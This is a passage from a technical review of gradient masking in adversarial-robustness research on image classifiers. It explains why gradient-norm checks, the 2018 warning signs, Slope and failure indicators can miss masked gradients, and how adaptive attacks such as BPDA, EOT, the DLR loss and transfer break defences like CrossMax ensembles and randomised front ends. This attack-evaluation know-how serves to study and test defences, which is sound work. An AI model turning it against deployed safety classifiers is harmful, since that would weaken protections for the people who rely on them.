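DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss does not change.

Saturation can be less obvious than this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a defence that weights training examples unequally in the cross-entropy loss, and found gradient masking that was hard to detect unless the attacker rescaled the logits.

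### Gradients that change direction too quickly

A gradient can also be accurate at every point and still be a poor guide. Suppose a loss depends on one pixel value x in this way:

h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The graph looks like a straight line with a very fine ripple. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises h by about 1, and the ripple never moves h by more than 0.01. But the ripple is steep, and it dominates the derivative:

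h′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

The gradient 1 + 10 cos(1000x) swings between −9 and 11. It is negative wherever cos(1000x) is below −0.1, which is about 47% of the time. Its root mean square is √51, or about 7, so a norm check would not detect a problem.

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 should raise x by the full amount, which always increases h by between 0.011 and 0.051. FGSM instead lowers x at 47% of starting points. If an image had 3,072 pixel values that all worked like this, the wrong moves would nearly cancel the right ones, and on average FGSM would gain less than a tenth as much as raising every value would. PGD with very small steps climbs to the top of the nearest ripple, which is never more than about 0.003 away, and gets stuck there. Larger steps take it from one ripple to another, but each step has little better than an even chance of going in the right direction.

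The gradient norm overstates how vulnerable the function is, while a gradient attack understates it. For a slope of 7, the first-order rule predicts a rise of about 0.22 within the budget, more than four times the largest possible rise. Comparing h at two points 8/255 apart would always reveal the true trend.

A real network is unlikely to have ripples this regular, but in the Inception v3 network that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the size of the gradients was a similarly poor guide to how useful they were to an attacker.

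The phrase "shattered gradients" originally referred to something very like this, though no attacker was involved. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* to explain why very deep networks are hard to train. They built small networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

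They also proved that in an ordinary network with standard random weights and L layers, the variance of the gradient, a measure of its size, is 1 at any depth, while the covariance between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L. Because the variance is 1, the covariance is also the correlation, which is about 0.001 after ten layers and 0.00000006 after 24. The correlation shrinks because a gradient adds up contributions from every path through the active neurons, and two inputs share fewer of these paths as depth grows. Two typical inputs each activate half the neurons in a layer, but only a quarter of the neurons are active for both, so at each layer only half of one input's active paths are also active for the other.

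In theory, gradients at nearby inputs become unrelated as these networks get deeper, but their typical size does not change, so measuring their norm cannot detect the problem. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve much more of the correlation between these gradients. With suitable rescaling, the correlation falls with depth L roughly as 1/√L instead of 1/2^L.

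Balduzzi and colleagues analyze networks before training, and they expect shattering to lessen as training proceeds. Their analysis therefore shows that a gradient can have a normal size and almost no useful structure, but not that trained classifiers commonly have such gradients. They also use the term more narrowly than Athalye and colleagues later did, treating shattering as separate from vanishing and exploding gradients. Athalye and colleagues also apply it to staircase functions, whose gradients are zero.

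### Substitute derivatives

Sometimes the gradient that a researcher measures isn't the network's own. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. To train such a network, researchers keep the step in the forward pass and use the derivative of a smooth curve in the backward pass. This substitute is a surrogate gradient. One common choice, which *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* uses, comes from the arctangent function. If u is the distance from the threshold, the substitute derivative is

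α / (2 (1 + (παu/2)²))

where α sets how sharply it peaks. The study uses α = 2, which gives 1 at the threshold, 0.29 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.09 at a distance of 1. The value keeps falling with distance but never reaches zero.

Any norm calculated through this curve depends partly on the curve's shape. Doubling α doubles the substitute derivative at the threshold and roughly halves it far away, which changes the norm of the input gradient even though the trained network still gives the same output for every image. The gradients are properly defined, and the study takes its stable norms as confirmation of this, but the curve would make each neuron's derivative finite and non-zero whether or not it helped an attacker.

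The same applies to BPDA. Its substitutes can work very well, as the crude ramps used against thermometer encoding did. We know those ramps worked because accuracy fell when the attack ran. Measuring the norm of their gradients beforehand would not have predicted that.

### One point and the whole ball

Even an accurate gradient describes the loss only at the point where someone measured it. An attacker may move anywhere within the budget, a region that researchers call a ball even though under an ℓ∞ budget it is a cube. If the loss L is smooth, its total rise along a straight path from x to x + δ is the sum of all the small rises along the way:

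L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(x + tδ) · δ dt

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the quantity inside the integral can never exceed ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at that point. This gives a bound that always holds:

rise in loss ≤ ε × (the largest ‖∇L‖1 anywhere in the ball)

A gradient's norm can be small at x and large elsewhere in the ball. Checking more points doesn't rule this out, because the largest norm in a sample never exceeds the true maximum, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on that maximum.

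Suppose the correct class in a two-class linear model leads by a margin of 10, and the budget lets an attacker reduce the margin by 15. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and its slope at the clean image is so small that the first-order rule predicts a rise of only 0.0007. But the attacker can reach a margin of −5, which raises the loss by about 5 and changes the predicted class. The largest gradient in the ball gives an upper bound of just under 15 on the rise, which is valid but about three times too high.

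Including curvature at the clean image barely helps, as it raises the prediction only to 0.006. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, explain the problem with a version of the mean value theorem. For any change δ, some point between x and x + δ has exactly the curvature needed to make the second-order formula correct:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ + ½ δᵀ ∇²L(x + h*δ) δ,  for some h* between 0 and 1

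The curvature at x may be completely different from the curvature at another point. This is especially likely when a network is very confident, because the slope and curvature of the cross-entropy loss are then both close to zero at x.

If the loss is not continuous, even the largest gradient in the ball does not limit how much the loss can change, because a staircase function can jump at points where it has no gradient. A certified bound is a stronger guarantee because it is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two figures.

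### Counting zeros in SOAR

Ma and colleagues also directly compare the number of zeros in masked and unmasked gradients, which is rare. Their method, second-order adversarial regularisation (SOAR), trains a network with a penalty on its estimated worst loss within the budget. The estimate uses the gradient and curvature at a single point. When they used the clean image as that point, the network became nearly 100% confident in its predictions. This made the gradient and curvature almost zero there, so the penalty lost its effect. They then switched to an image already altered by a random change and one PGD step, where the network was less confident.

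The table compares both versions against PGD adversarial training on small CIFAR-10 networks, at a budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used images built on a separate, undefended network. The last column shows accuracy under an attack using a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes.

| Training method | Average non-zero entries (of 3,072) | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under DLR attack |
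|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3,072 | 42.86% | 77.19% | 38.99% |
| SOAR, clean image | 1,043 | 89.24% | 2.86% | not reported |
| SOAR, attacked image | 3,069 | 56.06% | 79.25% | 18.25% |

The transfer attack shows that the clean-image version has almost no robustness, so its sparse gradients were a symptom of gradient masking. About two-thirds of its gradient entries are zero, and its accuracy under PGD is far higher than that of the other networks. On their own, these first two columns of figures could be mistaken for excellent evidence that sparse gradients protect a network.

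Ma and colleagues report only the average number of non-zero gradient entries, which is 1,043. This could mean that a typical image has zeros in two-thirds of its entries, or that two-thirds of the images have no gradient at all and the rest have a full one. Genuine sparsity should look more like the first pattern, but the network's extreme confidence makes the second plausible, since saturation tends to affect all of an image's entries at once. Researchers could tell the two apart by reporting the full distribution across images.

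Ma and colleagues took the high count for the attacked-image version, 3,069, as evidence that its gradients were not masked. Its transfer results supported this, as did an attack with no effective limit on the change, which reduced its accuracy to 0%. The same attack left 3.3% for adversarial training and 9.7% for the clean-image version. But having almost no zeros did not rule out gradients that misled PGD. The DLR attack reduced the attacked-image version's accuracy to 18.25%, well below the 38.99% for adversarial training. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left the attacked-image version with 51.37% accuracy, while the DLR attack left it with 0.97%.

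They suggest that the network may have become robust only to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, that its gradients may be partly masked, or that the second-order estimate may be too inaccurate at large budgets. They don't regard SOAR as a failed defence, since it kept 68.57% accuracy against one attack that uses only the network's confidence scores. That is a fair argument against calling the robustness wholly illusory, but the DLR result still limits robust accuracy to at most 18.25%.

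### Large gradients in privately trained networks

Masked gradients can also be unusually large. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The standard method shortens each example's training gradient to a maximum length C, then adds random noise scaled by a factor σ. It acts on gradients with respect to the weights and isn't designed to affect the input gradient. Earlier work had nevertheless suggested that some settings made networks more robust.

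Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested this on MNIST with two network designs. In one, with σ at 2 or 3 and C at 10, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. They then ran the boundary attack, which uses only the network's final label and needs no gradients. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, it succeeded on 98.3% and 93.6% of images for the two settings, compared with 19.1% for the same design trained without privacy. The private networks were much less robust than the non-private one, but this was not visible in the PGD results.

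Boenisch and colleagues found that gradients at the first fully connected layer ranged from about −10 to 10 in the ordinary networks and from −200 to 200 in private networks of the affected design. These private networks also had a higher share of zero gradients. In three other networks, configured to produce masking, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. The boundary attack succeeded on 80.7% to 95.3% of images for these three networks.

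A few very large entries among many zeros can produce a finite, non-zero norm, so these networks would probably pass the usual check. It is more useful to compare the norm with the result of an attack. Under the first-order rule, if the gradient is large, a small change to the image should raise the loss a lot. If PGD still fails, either the gradient is a poor guide or the attack is flawed. A truly robust network should have a small norm at ordinary images, so a norm well above zero counts somewhat against robustness, even though it passes the check.

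The comparison is only suggestive, because Boenisch and colleagues measured gradient sizes inside the network, while the first-order rule concerns the gradient at the input. Architecture also mattered, since the second design, trained with the same privacy settings, had less extreme gradients, and PGD succeeded against it without reaching a plateau.

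## Tests for hidden gradients and how often they err

Besides measuring a gradient's norm, researchers test for masking by comparing different attacks on the same network, as in the five signs of 2018, or by checking whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts. Both kinds of test can miss masked gradients or raise false alarms. The available counts of these errors come from small, hand-picked sets of defences, so they show that the errors happen but don't give a general rate.

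### Noise that passes all five signs

Popovic and colleagues list eight papers that treated the five signs as a sufficient test, including one on spiking networks. As a counterexample they chose Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a defence from 2019 that adds random noise inside a network every time it runs. If v is one of the network's weights, the network uses

v + α · η

instead. Here η is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution, scaled to the spread of the weights in that layer, and α is a multiplier that the network learns during adversarial training. The original PNI paper had checked for the five signs and found none.

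Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without this noise on ImageNet photographs. They attacked the noisy networks with ordinary ten-step PGD, then with PGD using EOT, which averages the gradient over several draws of the noise. The table shows the accuracy that remained for the version with one multiplier per layer. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 100 classes and DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000.

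| Network and budget | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At 4/255, the noise seemed to raise ResNet-50's accuracy by almost ten points, but under the better attack it lowered accuracy by more than six. All 16 noisy networks in the study followed this pattern, although the drop for the transformer was always less than two points. The noise also raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy, from 78.12% to 82.02% in the 4/255 case. This may be because it weakened the attacks used in training too, so the network learned less robustness and kept more of its clean accuracy.

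PNI can pass a check for the five signs because it masks gradients only partly. Most of the network's robustness comes from adversarial training and is real. The noise makes every gradient somewhat less accurate, which weakens all the white-box attacks without necessarily changing their order of strength. For example, PGD still reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, to 60.60% compared with 71.24%. The masking became visible only when Popovic and colleagues improved the attack and compared the results with those for the same network without noise.

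They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that even this may not cover every case. Their counterexample has a gap because they rely on the original paper's claim that PNI passes and don't report repeating all five checks on their own ImageNet networks.

### A gradient-free check on kernel machines

Researchers still use the second of the five signs, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* to models that classify an image by its weighted similarity to the training images. They ran white-box PGD alongside SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points.

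SPSA was the weaker attack on most of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, one kernel machine kept 69.11% accuracy under PGD and 82.87% under SPSA at a budget of 8/255. They take this as confirmation that masking is absent, which is too strong a conclusion. On a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, the same type of model kept 11.37% accuracy under PGD and 69.24% under SPSA at a budget of 40/255. An attack that misses so many adversarial examples could easily fail to expose a moderate amount of masking. Both attacks used the cross-entropy loss, so saturation would have hindered both.

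The check did find masking in one family, the Laplacian random feature classifiers. These approximate a kernel machine by passing the image through thousands of waves with random frequencies and learning a weight for each wave. One version kept high accuracy under white-box attacks even at very large budgets, but SPSA lowered it much further.

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to how the classifier draws its frequencies. The Laplacian version uses a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. The derivative of cos(wx) is −w sin(wx), so a wave with a frequency 1,000 times higher can contribute 1,000 times as much to the gradient without contributing any more to the output, like the fine ripple on a straight line in the earlier example. SPSA compares the loss at two separate points, so it is less sensitive to ripples that are short compared with the distance between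 those points. The Gaussian version also draws some high frequencies, but PGD can recover from the resulting bad steps. Checking for zero gradient norms would not help with the Laplacian version, since high frequencies make the gradient larger.

### Transfer attacks on a spiking detector

The same comparison is much less informative when the black-box attack fails. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) studied four spiking object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a photograph and label them. Kang and Baek measured the detectors' accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1.

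One detector, EMS-YOLO, behaved unusually. At a budget of 8/255, ten-step PGD cut its mAP from 0.528 to 0.042 but removed only 29% of its boxes. Most of the remaining boxes were wrong. A stronger attack, an adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps, removed 89% of the boxes but left a slightly higher mAP of 0.056. A weaker attack that does more damage is a possible sign of masking, and Kang and Baek give three reasons for rejecting that explanation:

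- Transfer attacks between EMS-YOLO and other detectors had almost no effect, whereas masking typically makes transfer attacks look stronger than white-box ones.
- A special attack that also disturbs the neurons' internal potentials did slightly more damage than PGD to EMS-YOLO, but had no measurable effect on the other three spiking detectors.
- The share of boxes removed rose steadily as the attack took more steps.

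The transfer result is weak evidence. A successful transfer attack can prove that a white-box attack missed something, but a transfer attack may fail because the source model is too different from the target. Here transfer failed in both directions, so these detectors may have few adversarial examples in common. Kang and Baek did not run attacks that query the detector repeatedly, which would have avoided this problem, and they leave the full AutoAttack suite to future work. The special attack also had only a small advantage over PGD. It lowered mAP by 94.4% and PGD lowered it by 92.0%, a difference of about 0.013 in mAP, while clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

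The third reason is the strongest. The attack's objective was to lower the detector's total confidence, not its mAP, and taking more steps did remove more boxes. A small increase in mAP therefore doesn't show that the attack was failing.

But the study's figures contain another warning sign. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of the boxes at a budget of 2/255, 72.2% at 4/255 and only 29.0% at 8/255. A well-optimised attack should not remove so many fewer boxes as its budget grows. The step size grew with the budget, so PGD may have overshot, which would explain why more steps helped. Even so, the gradient seems to be a poor guide over larger distances, and partial masking remains possible.

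### Does the loss rise as predicted?

Instead of comparing attacks, a researcher can take a single step and see what happens to the loss. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, turned this into a number in 2021. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the first-order rule predicts that an FGSM step of size η will raise the loss by η‖g‖1. Slope divides this prediction by the actual change:

S(x) = η‖g‖1 / ( L(x + δ) − L(x) )

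where δ is the step. Under an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm takes the place of the ℓ1 norm.

Suppose an image has the sparse gradient from the earlier example, with 30 entries of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere. Its ℓ1 norm is 3, so a step of size 0.01 should raise the loss by 0.03. Three possible results are:

| Actual change in loss | Slope | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.025 | 1.2 | The prediction is about right |
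| +0.1 | 0.3 | The direction is good, but the loss rises faster than predicted |
| −0.01 | −3 | The step lowered the loss, so the attack needs debugging |

Pintor and colleagues treat any value of 1 or more as ideal, and a value of zero or less as a sign of masking. They illustrate this with one image for each of several networks. An adversarially trained network scored 1.188 and an ordinary one 0.260. Defensive distillation scored 0.000 with the cross-entropy loss, because its gradient had vanished, and 1.003 when they used the logits directly. K-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer, scored −0.002, which means that the loss fell by about 500 times the predicted rise.

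Slope detects direction errors that a norm check would miss, but a value above 1 doesn't always mean the gradient is useful. For the rippled line h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the gradient is 11 where the ripple rises most steeply. A step of 0.01 should then raise h by 0.11, but raises it by only 0.0046, which gives a Slope of 24. Half a ripple away, where the gradient is −9, the step goes the wrong way and the Slope is −5.8. The two values average about 9, which counts as ideal even though the gradient is nearly useless at both points. Reporting the share of images with a negative Slope, and treating very large values as suspicious, would reduce this problem.

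### Measuring direction as well as size

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared five measures of masking on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, three of them undefended:

- Gradient norm is the average ℓ2 length of the input gradient.
- FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine of the angle between the changes that the two attacks make to an image. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
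- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive PGD steps, and is low when the attack keeps having to correct its course.
- Linearisation error is the relative error in predicting a logit, at a changed image, from its value and gradient at the clean image.
- Robustness information compares the gradient at the image with the direction that leads straight across the nearest decision boundary.

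To decide which networks had masked gradients, Gomes compared several attacks and looked especially for a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under stronger attacks. Gomes classed six of the 22 defended networks as masked, including those in the second, third and fourth rows of the table, which shows some of the results at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
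|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.742 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.101 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| PGD training at 16/255 | 39.0% | 33.0% | 0.008 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

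None of the six masked networks had a vanishing gradient. The network trained with FGSM at 16/255 had a gradient norm about 90 times that of its PGD-trained counterpart. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% on clean images to 77.0% under FGSM, but fell to zero under PGD. The network trained with Feature Scatter, a published defence, had almost exactly the same gradient norm as the one trained with PGD at 8/255, so the norm could not distinguish a masked network from an unmasked one.

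FGSM–PGD similarity was below 0.5 for all six masked networks and above 0.58 for the other 16 defended ones. PGD collinearity separated the two groups just as cleanly, and Gomes recommends these two measures. Robustness information performed worst, perhaps because it depends on how well another attack finds the decision boundary.

A low similarity score shows only that one gradient is a poor guide across the whole budget. This can be true of an ordinary network, since all three undefended networks also scored low, between 0.06 and 0.29. Gomes labelled the networks by comparing attacks, so his results show only that the measures agree with those comparisons. He also notes that scores depend on architecture, so a researcher would need a trustworthy robust network of the same design as a reference.

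The same data show how well some of the 2018 signs work. PGD with no limit on the change reduced five of the six masked networks to 0% accuracy, so the unbounded test flagged only the one that kept 4%. SPSA beat PGD on two of the six, by half a percentage point each. These weak results mattered little for four of the networks, because PGD alone had already reduced their accuracy to 11.5% or less. The other two, Feature Scatter and a related defence, kept 67.5% and 73.5% accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced both to 39%.

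### Six indicators of a failing attack

An attack can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with masking, such as stopping too soon. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, presented six automatic checks in 2022, each with a suggested repair:

1. Unavailable gradients: the gradient's norm is zero, or computing it produces an error. The repair is BPDA, which substitutes a usable derivative.
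2. Unstable predictions: the loss changes by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the image. The repair is EOT.
3. Silent success: the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that was not one. The repair is to keep the best point. This fault affected the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries.
4. Incomplete optimisation: the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The repair is more steps or larger ones.
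5. Transfer failure: the example fools a stand-in model but not the real one. The repair is a stand-in, and a loss, that take account of the whole defence.
6. Unconstrained failure: the attack fails even with no limit on the change. The repair is a different loss.

They applied these to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The budget was 8/255 for colour images and 0.5 for handwritten digits.

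| Defence | Main faults flagged | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
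| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

The original test of ensemble diversity used only ten PGD steps, and simply raising this to 100 removed all of the apparent robustness. Deep neural rejection adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, so the attack also had to avoid getting stuck in that class.

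The first indicator is essentially the norm check, and it flagged two of the seven defences. The other five had computable, nonzero gradients, yet their original tests overstated accuracy by 32 to 76 points. Masking did not cause all of that overstatement, but a researcher who relied on the norm alone would have accepted all five results.

Changing the loss could make an attack stronger or weaker. On defensive distillation, AutoAttack's version of PGD left 99% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. On the detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. For deep neural rejection, the class scores were often nearly equal, which made the denominator of the DLR loss tiny and the attack weak. Running both losses is much safer than running only one.

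The indicators seem less reliable as alarms. None fired for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, as Pintor and colleagues had hoped. But when they examined six well-regarded defences, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for each, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. One of the six was a network by Carmon and colleagues, trained with extra unlabelled images, on which the cross-entropy attack failed for four of ten images. Gomes reduced the same published defence to 0% accuracy with unbounded PGD, so the alarm may have been due more to the particular attack than to any masking in the network. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator fires.

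### Gradients that look meaningful to people

Another argument that a network's gradients are not masked is that they make sense to a human viewer. If someone starts from a blank image, changes it along the gradient towards the class "cat" and sees cat-like features appear, the gradient must contain real information. Adversarially trained networks often have this property. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, had it without adversarial training.

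The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and gives them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. The rule works as follows:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores.
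3. For each class, output the third-highest result across the layers.

The aim is to prevent a large error in one layer from determining the result. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, showed that the rule and the randomness together caused severe masking.

A small example shows how CrossMax can hide information from an attacker. Suppose three layers give cat and dog scores of (5, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 6), and the rule outputs each class's second-highest result because there are only three layers. Subtracting each layer's highest score gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−4, 0). Subtracting each class's highest score then changes nothing, because both are already 0. The outputs are 0 for cat and −2 for dog. The −2 comes entirely from the first layer, so the gradient doesn't show how to change the other two. Once the ranking changes, a different layer may supply the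 gradient. An ordinary average would give the attacker information from all three layers at every step.

The randomness added sharp spikes to the loss surface. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many random choices also revealed a more stable overall shape but left small spikes.

They also ran a test that Zimmerman and colleagues had proposed for checking an attack. The researcher replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A good attack should find all of them. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the original network is robust to use this test, because the modified network is built to have adversarial examples.

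Zhang and colleagues then combined existing techniques into a stronger attack. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they added each technique. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Build the examples with an average in place of CrossMax, then transfer them | 32.6% | 22.2% |
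| Also average gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also finish with a few steps on the real defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Also restart the finishing steps several times | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Of the additions to PGD, replacing CrossMax lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy the most, by 21.4 points. This fits the explanation that CrossMax was hiding useful directions. The real defence's gradients became useful again once the image was close to an adversarial example.

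The cat-like images were genuine, but they came from large, unrestricted changes. They showed that the gradient could lead towards a class over a long distance, but not that it could find small changes within a limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients do not make a network robust, although robust networks often have them.

### A randomised ensemble that withstood AutoAttack

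The gap between a standard test and an adaptive one can be even larger. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built networks to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, not to propose a defence. They placed a small image-cleaning network, or front end, before an existing classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with an extremely small learning rate.

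The front end was differentiable throughout, with no rounding, compression or randomness, and it included a skip connection, which usually helps gradients to flow. After training, it hardly changed the image. The combined network kept the original classifier's clean accuracy, but its gradients had become almost useless to PGD.

Boytsov and colleagues used a form of BPDA to get around the front end, taking the gradient from the classifier and ignoring the front end's derivative. They also built ensembles of three networks, with one chosen at random to answer each query. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training. Square is AutoAttack's query-based attack, which uses no gradients.

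| Target | PGD | Square | PGD that ignores the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not applicable |
| One network with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 2% | 76% | not applicable |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end stops only PGD and the random ensemble stops only Square. Square probably fails against the ensemble because it has to compare the results of successive queries, which may come from different networks. Together, the two defenses stop both attacks, but an attacker who knows about the front end can still make nearly all of the ensemble's predictions wrong.

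A function can stay close to its input and still have a very different derivative. If the front end computes x + r(x), the correction r(x) may be tiny everywhere but rise and fall steeply, like the ripple in the earlier example. Boytsov and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it. At the ends of the distribution, the front-end networks' gradient values were more extreme than those of ordinary networks by a factor of ten to a hundred.

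Their check for numerical faults found no infinite or undefined gradients, and only 10–30% of entries were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, with or without the front end. These networks would have passed a norm check, and counting near-zero entries would not have distinguished them from ordinary networks.

The effect was strongest when the classifier had already had adversarial training. With a training budget of 2/255, a random ensemble with front ends had 94.4% clean accuracy and kept 90.8% under AutoAttack, including EOT and the Square attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the collection Bunzel analysed kept 75.28%. When Boytsov and colleagues built adversarial examples on the classifiers without their front ends and transferred them to the full ensemble, its accuracy fell to 18.2%. The 90.8% and 18.2% figures come from 500 images, with a margin of error of less than four points,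 so chance cannot explain the gap.

AutoAttack isn't always weak against random ensembles. When Boytsov and colleagues combined three different adversarially trained designs without front ends, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to slightly below the average for the separate networks under PGD. But its usual settings can give misleading results. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning suggesting its randomised version, which contains only gradient attacks and leaves out Square.

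Some of the 2018 signs would have helped detect hidden gradients here. As the attacker's budget grew, the front-end networks lost accuracy much more slowly than ordinary adversarially trained networks, and their accuracy did not reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel across its full range.

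## How training produces gradients that are truly sparse

Most of the sparse gradients described so far were symptoms of masking, but a gradient can also be sparse because the network really responds very little to small changes in most of its input. The best-understood way to produce such a network is adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attacker. By the first-order rule, the damage this attacker does is proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. To limit the damage, training has to lower this norm, which tends to drive the gradient's weaker entries towards zero.

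### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier this can be shown exactly. Let the classifier compute a score w · x and answer according to its sign, and let the correct label y be +1 or −1. The loss is g(−y w · x), where g is an increasing function, such as g(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ) for logistic regression. The most damaging ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier is the FGSM step, which here is δ = −yε · sign(w). Each change reduces the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and the loss under attack is

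g( ε‖w‖1 − y w · x )

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used this formula to work out what adversarial training does to a single weight. One training step changes wᵢ by an amount proportional to

y xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ)

The term y xᵢ moves the weight towards agreement with the label. The other term pulls the weight towards zero with strength ε, however small the weight is. If ε = 0.031 and a pixel value averages 0.02 above its midpoint in one class and 0.02 below it in the other, the pull towards zero is stronger than the push from the data, so the weight shrinks. If the pixel differed by 0.1 in each direction, the weight could grow.

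An ℓ2 attacker would raise the loss to g(ε‖w‖2 − y w · x) instead. The pull on each weight is then εwᵢ/‖w‖2, which fades as the weight gets smaller. Suppose the data loss for one weight is ½(w − 0.05)², so that fitting the data alone would set the weight to 0.05. Adding an ℓ1 penalty of 0.1|w| moves the best value to exactly 0, while a squared penalty of 0.1 · ½w² moves it only to about 0.045.

The input gradient of this loss is the weight vector multiplied by a single number, so a classifier with sparse weights has a sparse input gradient. Chalasani and colleagues' theorem covers the average effect of one training step, not the final weights. It also assumes that the weak features are independent of the others once the label is known. By the same theorem, a weight at exactly zero moves off zero at the next step if its feature has any connection with the label. Weights on weak features should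 therefore stay near zero but rarely equal it.

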